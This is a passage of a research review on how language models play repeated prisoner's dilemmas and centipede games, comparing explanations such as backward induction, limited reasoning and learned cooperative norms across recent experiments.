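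Estimates from one game helped to predict play in the others, so they do more than relabel the behavior they were fitted to. But preferences measured with 15 simpler choice tasks did not consistently predict play in the games. The method also can't always separate a preference from an error. A model that contributes little may put little weight on others' payoffs, or it may fail to account for the later benefits, and different combinations of the two can fit the same data similarly well.

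### When one line of prompt changes the play

Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas, short descriptions of what to value. The models' estimated preferences broadly followed these descriptions. If a sentence or two can make a model selfish or generous, its usual cooperation may be just another role, one it plays by default.

Human cooperation depends on wording too. In an experiment with 200 people, *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* found that exposure to economic terms changed how likely participants were to expect others to follow a rule, and that these expectations correlated strongly with participants' own behavior. A change of wording can therefore alter behavior without changing the underlying norm, because whether people follow the norm depends on whether they expect others to.

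This reply works only for prompts that change what an agent expects of others, such as telling a model that its partner has a reputation for competing. Telling a model to care only about its own payoff replaces the preference itself. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners of good reputation and 41.5% with partners of bad reputation. Self-interest could explain much of this gap, since early cooperation is more worthwhile with a partner who is likely to return it. Self-interest can't explain why Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners of good reputation, but not always with equally generous partners of bad reputation.

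Even if a preference changes, the original one may have been real. Someone who bargains hard for an employer and shares freely with friends may be sincere in both cases. An agent that acts for a user is supposed to adopt some of that user's goals, so the role-play objection is strongest when an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the game, changes how a model plays.

### A habit from games with no known end

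Most dealings between people have no announced last round. A model that learned from accounts of them might learn that returning cooperation benefits the player, and then apply this in round 10 of 10, where it doesn't. Cooperating in that round would then be both a learned norm and a mistake.

Psychologists have made this argument about people. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* describes the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people turn strategies that have worked for them into automatic habits and apply these in unfamiliar situations unless they stop to think. *Super-additive cooperation* sets out an evolutionary version, in which our ancestors could rarely be sure that they would never meet someone again. Treating a future partner badly did them more harm than being needlessly kind to a stranger, so natural selection favored kindness.

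The models' explanations of their choices are at least consistent with such a habit. In the 20-round game, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all described some of their early moves as tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat may be good play when the end is hidden, as in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it also makes sense early in a game with a known end, so these explanations don't show that a model would misapply it in the last round.

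Habits can also wrongly steer agents away from cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 wrote about leverage and bargaining chips, although the task involved no market. Explicit reasoning about withholding or leverage appeared in 39.3% of its private thoughts, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

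Research on people also offers some replies to the argument. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that people have to recognize a new situation as similar before they can apply an old habit, and this may take thought. People may also cooperate with strangers because of an abstract principle such as the Golden Rule, which they need not have learned from repeated dealings. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* argues that many people really do prefer to cooperate, even when it leaves them worse off, if they expect others to do the same.

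De Melo and colleagues have evidence against the crudest version of the habit argument for language models. They ran a control game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The reasoning models they tested cooperated every time, even with extortionate partners who had bad reputations, so these models were not copying their partners regardless of the payoffs. Older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. The control game doesn't show whether the newer models account for the last round, which is where the habit would go wrong.

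*The Rules We Live By* borrows a test from David Lewis that helps separate norms from errors. A habit is under an agent's rational control if the agent would drop it once it stopped serving the agent's desires. As with limited reasoning, researchers can apply the test by prompting a model to think about the last round. If the model then defects, its earlier cooperation was probably a misapplied habit, and so a case of bounded rationality. If it still cooperates, it may value cooperation itself, or it may have understood that defecting would serve it better but failed to act on this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links such failures in games to a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

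A habit can also become a value. Bicchieri gives the example of a smoker who avoids smoking in public places for fear of a reprimand, comes to see the merit of the rule, and then follows it even when alone. Similarly, a model could start cooperating out of habit from open-ended games and later keep cooperating however much it reasons about the last round. Whether this cooperation is an error depends on whose goal we use as the standard, not on how it began. The model may prefer to cooperate with a cooperator in round 10, but a user who wanted only points still loses 2 points.

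## What each view predicts and which experiments can test it

The four views often predict the same move, so an experiment can distinguish them only where their predictions differ. The table gives each view's predictions for an agent that knows it is playing ten rounds for the standard payoffs. The classical view treats cooperation as an error but doesn't explain what causes the error, so the "mistake" column describes an agent that makes no mistakes.

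| | Cooperation is a mistake | Cooperation can be rational | Limited reasoning | Learned norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last round, cooperative partner** | Defects | Defects, except perhaps against a copy | Defects if it notices the end; noise alone allows at most 50% cooperation | Cooperates if it trusts the partner |
| **Rounds just before the last** | Defects | Cooperates, then stops near the end | Cooperates until the end comes into view | Cooperates |
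| **Partner known to be a tit-for-tat program** | Cooperates, then defects in the last round | Cooperates, then defects in the last round | Cooperates, but may miss the last-round gain | Cooperates, unless the norm doesn't cover programs |
| **Copy as partner** | Defects from round 1 | May cooperate even in the last round | No special effect | No special effect |
| **Longer horizon** | Defects throughout | Cooperates for more rounds | Cooperates for more rounds | Cooperates throughout |
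| **Repeated experience** | No change | Depends on how partners behaved | Defects earlier as it learns | No change while partners cooperate |
| **More reasoning** | Defects from round 1 | Defects only near the end | Defects more and earlier | Little change |
| **Larger stakes (all payoffs multiplied)** | No change | No change | Cooperates less in the last round | No change if the norm weighs the partner's loss |
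| **Neutral labels** | No change | No change | Changes if it was recalling a stock answer | May cooperate less if words trigger the norm |

### Where the predictions differ

The last round with a cooperative partner is the most useful one to examine. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) points out that defecting in that round is best whatever a player believes about the partner. A model that regularly cooperates there is therefore following a norm, reasoning from its similarity to the partner, or failing to work out what the last round means. To test for reasoning from similarity, an experimenter can replace a partner that is a copy of the model with an unrelated model that has made the same moves. A model that reasons from similarity should then defect, while one that follows a norm should keep cooperating. Prompting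 the model to think about the last round helps to show whether it had failed to work out what that round means.

Last-round defection is harder to interpret. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth might be protecting its reputation, noticing the end only when it arrives, or following a norm but doubting its partner. Suppose the prompt states that the partner will return cooperation through round 8 and then defect in rounds 9 and 10 whatever happens. An agent that cooperates only to gain later rewards should defect from round 8, because cooperating then can no longer bring any. An agent that doesn't look ahead wouldn't defect until round 9, and neither would one that follows a norm of returning cooperation, since the partner is still cooperating in round 8.

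Early cooperation with a known tit-for-tat program supports no view over the others, because even the classical view recommends it.

A longer game gives more cooperative rounds under both the reputation argument and most models of limited reasoning. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a theory with a sharper prediction. Each player chooses one probability of following grim trigger and applies it in every round, so nobody can plan to deviate only at the end. Let *H* be the number of rounds, and let *T*, *R* and *P* be the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, for mutual cooperation and for mutual defection. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if and only if

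(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*).

With the standard payoffs, players who almost always follow grim trigger can cooperate in every round only if the game has at least three rounds. Such a player is about equally likely to defect first in any round. Defecting first gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each later round. In a three-round game, the possible gains (2 + 2 + 2) equal the possible losses (4 + 2 + 0). These players could therefore cooperate in every round of a ten-round game, including the last, but not in a two-round game. An agent with a cooperative norm should cooperate in both.

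Repeated experience can change a language model's play only if the prompt carries information from one game to the next or developers train the model further. *SODE* (2026) describes a society of five agents that see totals of past moves but never learn who made them. It records the round in which defection first occurs and checks whether this happens earlier from game to game. Agents would defect earlier if they learned to look ahead, but also if they grew to distrust other players.

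Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number is a good test for noise and for indifference to small gains. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a design with five models, ten scales and a total of 10,000 ten-round games between agents running the same model. Changing the payoffs relative to one another separates the views less well. When Pal and colleagues raised the gain from defecting in steps, most of their models became less cooperative, which is consistent with every view that allows cooperation.

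### What average cooperation rates hide

Agents that behave differently can all average 90% cooperation over ten-round games: one that defects only in round 10, one that makes one random slip per game, and one that cooperates throughout nine games and defects throughout the tenth. The average also depends on the mix of partners. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperates and in one round with a program that always defects, which averages 55%. Affonso notes that a model that values cooperation for its own sake and one that cooperates strategically can have the same average, although only the second exploits its partner at the end.

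An average also doesn't show how stable the behavior is. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. One of them, Qwen3 8B, cooperated in every round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but in almost none when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first.

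Total scores have the same weakness. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received lower penalties when they knew the number of rounds, and interprets this as evidence that they adapted to the game's structure. But lower penalties suggest more cooperation, and backward induction predicts less cooperation when players know when the game will end.

### Conditions for a valid test

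Backward induction applies only if the players know the last round, or at least an upper limit on the number of rounds. Many prompts give neither. The standard prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the game only as "played repeatedly against another player". Cooperation under such a prompt is not evidence against the classical view. Pal and colleagues isolate the effect of the horizon by comparing a prompt that announces exactly ten rounds with a nearly identical one that announces at least ten.

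A model can also respond to the stated horizon without using it to reason backwards. Teo had four agents contribute to a common fund for ten rounds. Qwen 2.5 32B gave 1.8 to 3.3 more of its 20 tokens per round under an indefinite horizon than under a finite one. Yet when the prompt marked the last round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. Comparing only the two horizons would not have revealed this.

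The agent also has to understand the payoffs and be given a goal. Researchers can check its understanding with a control game where cooperating always earns more, as de Melo and colleagues did. In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues told models that the final reward was the total number of points, but didn't tell them to maximize it. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost constant defection, Llama 3.3 70B played grim trigger, and GPT-5 still cooperated in some situations. The prompt didn't specify a last round, so constant defection is a poor way to earn points from a partner who might reciprocate. The added sentence may have worked more as a cue to compete than as a goal.

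Experimenters should also know how the partner behaves and how the model thinks it behaves. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026), a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played against fixed programs without knowing which one it faced. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, it had misidentified its partner by the end of its reasoning. As mutual defections built up in the history, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and it defected in return. In a game with a known end, an experimenter could mistake these defections for unravelling.

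### How Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their results

The last condition, recording the replies correctly, is easy to overlook. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that they had recorded replies incorrectly in their own experiment and had also misjudged what the players knew about the horizon.

The first version of the paper, from early 2026, compared cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward induction solution. It described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, in which the players knew the upper limit. Backward induction applies to such games. But the games the models actually played all lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts showed only the current round number, so the models knew neither the length nor the limit.

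Backward induction therefore had no last round to start from, and nothing in the prompt gave a model more reason to defect in round 15 than in round 5. The game is closer to one with an indefinite horizon, where conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium. For this reason, the corrected version reports how much the models cooperated without scoring it against any equilibrium.

The recording error came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Reasoning models sometimes used the whole limit for hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and in 19 moves by GPT-5-mini. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game, much as it would if cooperation were unravelling. The paper's first version credited the model with "strategic defection timing", a claim that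 Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn. The table shows cooperation by all seven models with and without the empty replies.

| Rounds | As first recorded | Without empty replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Deleting Kimi K2's empty replies shrinks the decline from about 14 percentage points to 5. Even the corrected figures may differ from what an experiment without empty replies would have found, because Kimi K2's partners had already responded to defections it never chose. The model may also have run out of tokens most often in the hardest rounds, which would make its remaining moves unrepresentative.

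### What written reasoning can show about motive

The reasoning a model writes before it moves may help us identify its motive. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such reasoning to people thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into how they reason. The main problem is that written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. Researchers can test for faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the results depend on the task as well as the model, so a model that reasons faithfully on exam questions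 may not do so in the prisoner's dilemma.

Chaipat and colleagues ran such tests on 250 games of 30 rounds. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which type of partner it would name and which move it would choose. The model tended to settle on a view of its partner first, typically 29% of the way through the text against a program that always defects and 88% against tit-for-tat. It settled on a move only near the end. Deleting a sentence could also change what the model was likely to write later. The reasoning therefore seems to influence the choice.

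But what a model writes is not a complete account of its reasoning. Chaipat and colleagues also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They found ideas such as exploitation and punishment in that activity even when the model hadn't written about them. A model may be guarding against exploitation while writing only about points.

This limits what we can conclude from Affonso's reasoning data. In the last round, Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit. Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about strategy and defection in round 10. Their moves also changed in round 10, so they had evidently recognized it as the last round. The Claude text fits a cooperative norm, but a count of words like "fairness" can't show that fairness determined the move. A better test would be to remove or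 rewrite those sentences and check whether the model still cooperates.

Written reasoning is more useful for ruling out simple mistakes. If a model writes that round 10 is the last and that defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3, it hasn't overlooked the end or misread the payoffs. If it doesn't mention the last round, it may still have taken it into account. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), which tests models on poker, separates two questions that also apply here: whether the stated conclusion follows from the reasoning, and whether the move matches the conclusion. A mismatch between conclusion and move suggests the knowing-doing gap mentioned earlier, not a cooperative norm.

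### A game that models already know

Some researchers disguise the prisoner's dilemma so that a model can't simply recall an answer from its training text. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* describes prompts that never name the game or mention prison. Affonso labeled the moves in each game with a random pair of letters.

The labels given to moves can strongly affect whether models cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated in all 50 rounds when asked only for a move, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs did not eliminate this pattern, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did.

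Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models don't lack competence, but that a response to these words suppresses equilibrium play. Their other results cast doubt on the models' competence. Across 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama 3 70B in none. The effect of the labels is evidence against the idea that these models calculated their moves from the payoffs. But we can't tell from it whether they recalled a stock answer or followed a norm, because on Bicchieri's account a situation can trigger a norm automatically.

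Other models cooperate without the familiar words. Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in the first round in all 50 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41. But a model might still recognize the game from its payoffs, because 3, 0, 5 and 1 are the usual textbook numbers.

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, which removed any reason to defect at the end. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data showed some last-round defection of this kind. For these models, defection in round 10 of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of backward induction, because they may have learned that players defect at the end without learning why. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized the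 game, but their answers predicted none of the measured behavior.

Even the order of the options can change the result. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two moves in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate game, groups of agents had to settle on a shared name from a list. When all the agents saw the names in the same order, several groups agreed from the first interactions, which Bin Tareaf at first took as evidence that the models were recalling a known experiment. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, most groups still agreed, but only after a period of negotiation that the fixed order had hidden.

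## Whether AI agents look ahead in games played move by move

When players move in turn, backward induction gives a best move at every decision, so researchers can check a model's choices one at a time. To find these moves by looking ahead, a model must be able to solve a game tree (a branching diagram of all possible moves and outcomes), search it even when the prompt asks only for a move, and act on the result. The best current models solve small game trees well. There is less evidence on whether models search the tree without being told to and act on what they find, and much of it comes from older models.

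### Solving a game tree on request

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the ability to look ahead. It contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of rational decision making, including backward induction and subgame perfection. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from templates, and people checked a tenth of them.

The sample question on backward induction uses a game with up to three moves. Alice first chooses A or B, and Bob can then end the game or give Alice a final choice. The payoffs below list Alice's points first.

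| Alice's first move | If Bob ends the game | If Bob continues, Alice chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 3 | 6, 2 and 3, 6 |
| **B** | 2, 5 | 5, 4 and 1, 7 |

If Alice chooses A, she would take 6 points over 3 at her last move. That would leave Bob with 2, so he ends the game first for 3, and Alice gets 4. If she chooses B, she would take 5 over 1 at her last move. That would leave Bob with 4, so he ends the game first for 5, and Alice gets 2. She therefore chooses A. But the sample question only asks what Alice should do at her last move after A, so a model only has to see that 6 is more than 3. The sample question on subgame perfection takes just as little reasoning, since one player offers the other $30 out of $100 and the other gets nothing by refusing. A correct answer to either question is no evidence that a model can work backwards through several moves.

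The scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models, answering 63.6% of all questions correctly. Raman and colleagues graded the questions by difficulty, and from grade 9 of 13 upwards it did about as well as random guessing. It did worse than guessing when it had to find the best reply to a known move. It did well on level-k questions about classic games, even though level-k reasoning consists of best replies. It may have recognized those games instead of working them out.

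In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) made the games much harder to recognize by writing a program that generates new card games with betting. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The researchers solved 27 of the games and scored the models' decisions in 24 of those by regret. Like backward induction, regret compares a move with the best available one, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal, and it is measured as the number of chips the move gives up.

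OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret move in 99.1% of its decisions, and its rate hardly fell in the harder games. Most other leading models chose one in 87 to 95% of decisions in the hardest third of the scored games. The weakest models, including Llama 3.3 70B, chose one in 89% of decisions in the easiest games and 69% in the hardest.

These games are short, and GPT-6 Astra made fewer than three moves per deal on average. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so we can learn little about them from the scores. The games are also zero-sum, which leaves no room for cooperation. Still, a model that plays unfamiliar games this well could surely solve a six-move centipede game. If it chose to pass in one, we would have to explain that by its preferences, its beliefs about its partner, or a failure to use its abilities.

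### Searching without a request to search

Models don't always reason as deeply as they can. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that leading models of the time chose best replies in one-round games when the prompt called for a particular depth of reasoning, but limited their own depth when it didn't.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that people do something similar in games they have never seen. The study also tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, whose payoff predictions for 121 games were closer to the game-theoretic values than those of the ordinary language models, but still some way off. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) adds that the judgments of more advanced reasoning models increasingly resemble those of programs that simulate play. This is only indirect evidence of search, because different methods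 can produce similar answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for search directly in the text that models write before they move. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and the first to line up four wins. They chose it over chess and Go, which are so common in training text that a model might play them from memory.

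Their tournament had 27 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and each pair played four games. Developers of proprietary models release only summaries of the reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analyzed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 converted each of the resulting 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves the playing model had explicitly considered, with the opponent's replies below the model's own moves, and so on.

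The models searched ahead, but not far. The deepest line in a search tree averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, and most models were near the bottom of that range. Earlier research estimated that people search four to six moves ahead in the same game. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the earlier researchers couldn't read people's thoughts and had to infer the depth from their moves.

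OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Models that considered more first moves also tended to win more often. After controlling for this, Chen and colleagues found no detectable link between search depth and win rate.

### Whether the search decides the move

Chen and colleagues compared two models for predicting the language model's move, to find out which parts of the tree influenced its choice. Both score positions with a formula based on simple features, such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the lines that the language model wrote out, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. The myopic model scores only the positions right after the first move.

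Suppose a language model considers two moves. The first leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply cuts this to 1. The second leads to a position worth 3, which the best reply cuts to 2. The myopic model predicts that the language model will choose the first move, and the full-tree model predicts that it will choose the second.

The myopic model predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree model did. In the turns where the two predictions differed and one was correct, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. Chen and colleagues also fitted a mixture with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every language model. In earlier research on people, the tree-search model had done better.

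They then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again:

| Text deleted | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but keeping the chosen move's immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the deeper look-ahead | 2.1–3.7% |

Deleting the final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move from what the models had written changed at most 1.2% of moves. So the models used what they had written about the chosen move, but the deeper look-ahead had almost no effect on which move they played.

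This argument has a gap, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may also include a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, such as that the move is safe. If so, keeping that paragraph would preserve the result of the deeper search even after the search was removed. The myopic model's better predictions do not have this problem, but they depend on a simple scoring formula that may misjudge later positions.

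Shadarevian and colleagues found some evidence that deeper planning helps. Language models rated the planning in 9,778 pieces of reasoning from the card games, on a scale from 0 (no look-ahead) to 3 (several linked "if this, then that" steps). An extra point on this scale went with a gain that was 0.93 chips per game larger in the games where the best move depended most on later play. This is a correlation, and better players may simply write more about the future. The card-game models were also newer on the whole, so the results of Chen and colleagues may not hold for them.

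Four-in-a-row also differs from the games researchers use to study cooperation. It starts with 36 possible moves, so considering more of them is valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring long sequences of moves may even be sensible if a model loses track of the board. A centipede game has only two options at each decision, and the prompt can list every payoff, so considering more options can't help and looking further ahead is easy.

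Written reasoning may also leave out things the model has worked out. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied games with hidden information in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), using open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. The models' internal activity held more accurate information about the state of the game than their statements did, but it was less accurate when the answer took several steps of inference.

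### How people play the centipede game

Under backward induction, the first player in a centipede game should take the money at once. In the first major experiment, *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that people rarely do. The first player could take 40 cents immediately, or pass and get only 20 cents if the second player then took the money. First players took the money at once in 37 of 662 games. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls this pattern perhaps the most replicated finding about the game, and notes that people stop later when the game is longer. When the total stays constant instead of growing, most people stop at the first opportunity.

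One explanation is that most people can't do the induction. If so, expert chess players should behave differently. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in *Field Centipedes* (2009). Of the chess players who moved first, 69% took the money immediately, including every grandmaster. Students also played closer to the equilibrium when their opponents were chess players, which suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter as well as skill.

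Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got a different result in *Checkmate* (2011). Their chess players almost never took at once, although according to *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022), both experiments used six decisions and a sum that doubled with each pass, with 80% for the taker. The chess players also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from a fixed range to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the range is 1 to 9, a player who reaches 90 can force a win, and so can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game, so passing is poor evidence that a person can't reason backwards.

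*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for the six-move game solved at the start of this report. People played one of two versions, which differed only in what happened if nobody took. The 162 people in one version knew that both players would then get 140 each, while the 164 in the other knew that both would get nothing. Backward induction gives the same solution for both versions, because the second player does best by taking 180 at move 6 either way.

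In the version that ended in nothing, people became about 12 percentage points more likely to take with each decision, while in the version that ended in an even split, the chance stayed at roughly 20%. At that rate, about a quarter of games would reach the split. In the even-split version, 30% of first players took immediately the first time they played, and 15% did the second time.

Each person also took a test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer, but their scores didn't predict how they played. Those who departed from the backward induction solution did tend to be more generous in a separate task about dividing points. Like the results from the chess players, this suggests that people pass partly because of their preferences, and not only because their reasoning is limited.

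### Eight models at six decision points

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the same two games to eight language models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Four were OpenAI models: GPT-5.1, the later GPT-5.4, and two smaller versions of the latter called Mini and Nano. The other four were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

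The prompt listed all the payoffs and called the two actions X and Y, without naming the game. Saponara and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and required a one-letter answer. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each letter as the first token of its reply, which gives the chance of taking at each decision without playing many games. They did this at all six decisions, so even a model that would take at move 1 was given a prompt for move 5 stating that both players had passed so far.

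One kind of instruction told the model that it was taking part in an experiment, and the other told it to predict what a human participant would choose. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of instruction or the ending.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B were almost certain to take at most decisions, as was GPT-5.4 from the third decision on. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B were less likely to take at move 4, and also at move 6 when passing led to the even split. Only GPT-5.1 was clearly cooperative. It always passed when the game ended in an even split, and when the game ended in nothing, it became likely to take only in the second half.

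GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 came out less than six months apart, but the experiment by Saponara and colleagues shows that one version's play doesn't reliably predict the next version's. They suggest that OpenAI may have reduced the newer model's tendency to say what users want to hear, though their experiment doesn't test this.

GPT-5.1's pass at move 6 is especially informative because that decision requires no look-ahead. Taking gives the model 180 points and its partner 60, while passing gives each of them 140. Passing gives the model 40 fewer points and its partner 80 more, so maximizing the joint payoff could explain it. Giving the partner's points less weight than its own could also explain it, since a model that adds *a* times its partner's points to its own passes if 140 + 140*a* > 180 + 60*a*, or *a* > 1/2. Another possible explanation is a penalty for inequality, since a model that subtracts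 *b* times the gap between the two payoffs from its own passes if 140 > 180 − 120*b*, or *b* > 1/3. GPT-5.1 may also have been reciprocating its partner's earlier passes, or it may have failed to compare 180 with 140.

The models were instructed to make the choice they most preferred, or to predict a person's choice. The prompt didn't require them to earn as many points as possible, so passing did not go against an instruction.

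### Assigning social preferences

Saponara and colleagues then tried to change the models' play by giving them preferences. They used social value orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome. It comes from six choices about dividing points between oneself and another person, and takes the form of an angle:

angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)].

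On this scale, people between −12° and 22° count as individualists, and those between 22° and 57° as cooperative. In the prompt, Saponara and colleagues gave the model the six choices of a real participant from the human experiment, along with the resulting angle and label, and told it to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among people.

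More generous profiles generally made the models less likely to take. Saponara and colleagues fitted a curve to all eight models' choices at each decision. The table gives the chance of taking, according to these curves, for two angles that were common in the human sample.

| Decision | Individualist (8°) | Cooperative (37°) |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, even split at the end | 26% | 12% |
| Move 3, even split at the end | 70% | 35% |
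| Move 5, even split at the end | 75% | 44% |
| Move 6, even split at the end | 54% | 33% |
| Move 6, nothing at the end | 90% | 93% |

In the last row, the more generous profile makes taking slightly more likely. This makes sense because passing then would leave both players with nothing.

The low figure for individualists at move 1 may not be a mistake. As shown earlier, passing there is worthwhile if the second player is more than one-in-seven likely to pass too. Beliefs about the partner can't explain the 54% at move 6, because no one moves afterwards. A player who cares mostly about their own points should prefer 180 to 140, but the models passed almost half the time on average. Some of them evidently failed to connect the preferences in the prompt with the payoffs, even when they only had to compare two payoffs.

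The assigned preferences brought the models' play closer to people's. The average gap between the models' and people's chances of taking fell from 46 to 28 percentage points with the even split, and from 32 to 24 without it. But in the version that ended in nothing, an agent that took with a 50% chance at every decision was still closer to people than six of the eight models. The models' own answers to the six choice questions did not predict how they played by default. These answers changed with the order of the options, so they may not measure a stable preference.

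### Why early taking says little about backward induction

The models that took almost everywhere may not have worked back from the end of the game, because a much simpler rule leads to the same moves. A player can compare taking now with what they would get if the other player took next. Taking now is better each time, giving 30 rather than 20 at move 1, 60 rather than 30 at move 2, and 90 rather than 40 at move 3. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) makes this property part of its definition of the centipede games it studies. In those games, a player who looks one move ahead and expects the other player to take therefore behaves exactly like one who has worked back from the end. The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who ignores the future entirely also defects in every round.

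In a level-k model, how early a player takes depends on how level 0 is assumed to play, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, only players at fairly high levels take early, but if level 0 always takes, a level-1 player also takes at once.

The comprehension test gives a more direct reason for doubt. Saponara and colleagues gave the models the same questions about the rules as human participants. Most models got all of them right more than 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B did so less than 23% of the time, and two of these three were among the models that took almost everywhere. GPT-5.4 Nano nearly always failed a question about what the second player gets by passing at move 2 if the first player then takes. The answer is 30 points, which a player must know to see why taking 60 is better. GPT-5.4 Nano is therefore unlikely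 to have taken at move 2 because of a correct calculation of this kind.

Gemma 4 31B's play is harder to interpret because it chose to take at most decisions and was not among the models that failed the test. It may have solved the game, but it could also have used the one-step rule or picked the option with the larger number beside it. Its reasoning was switched off, so we have no text that could help us tell which it did.

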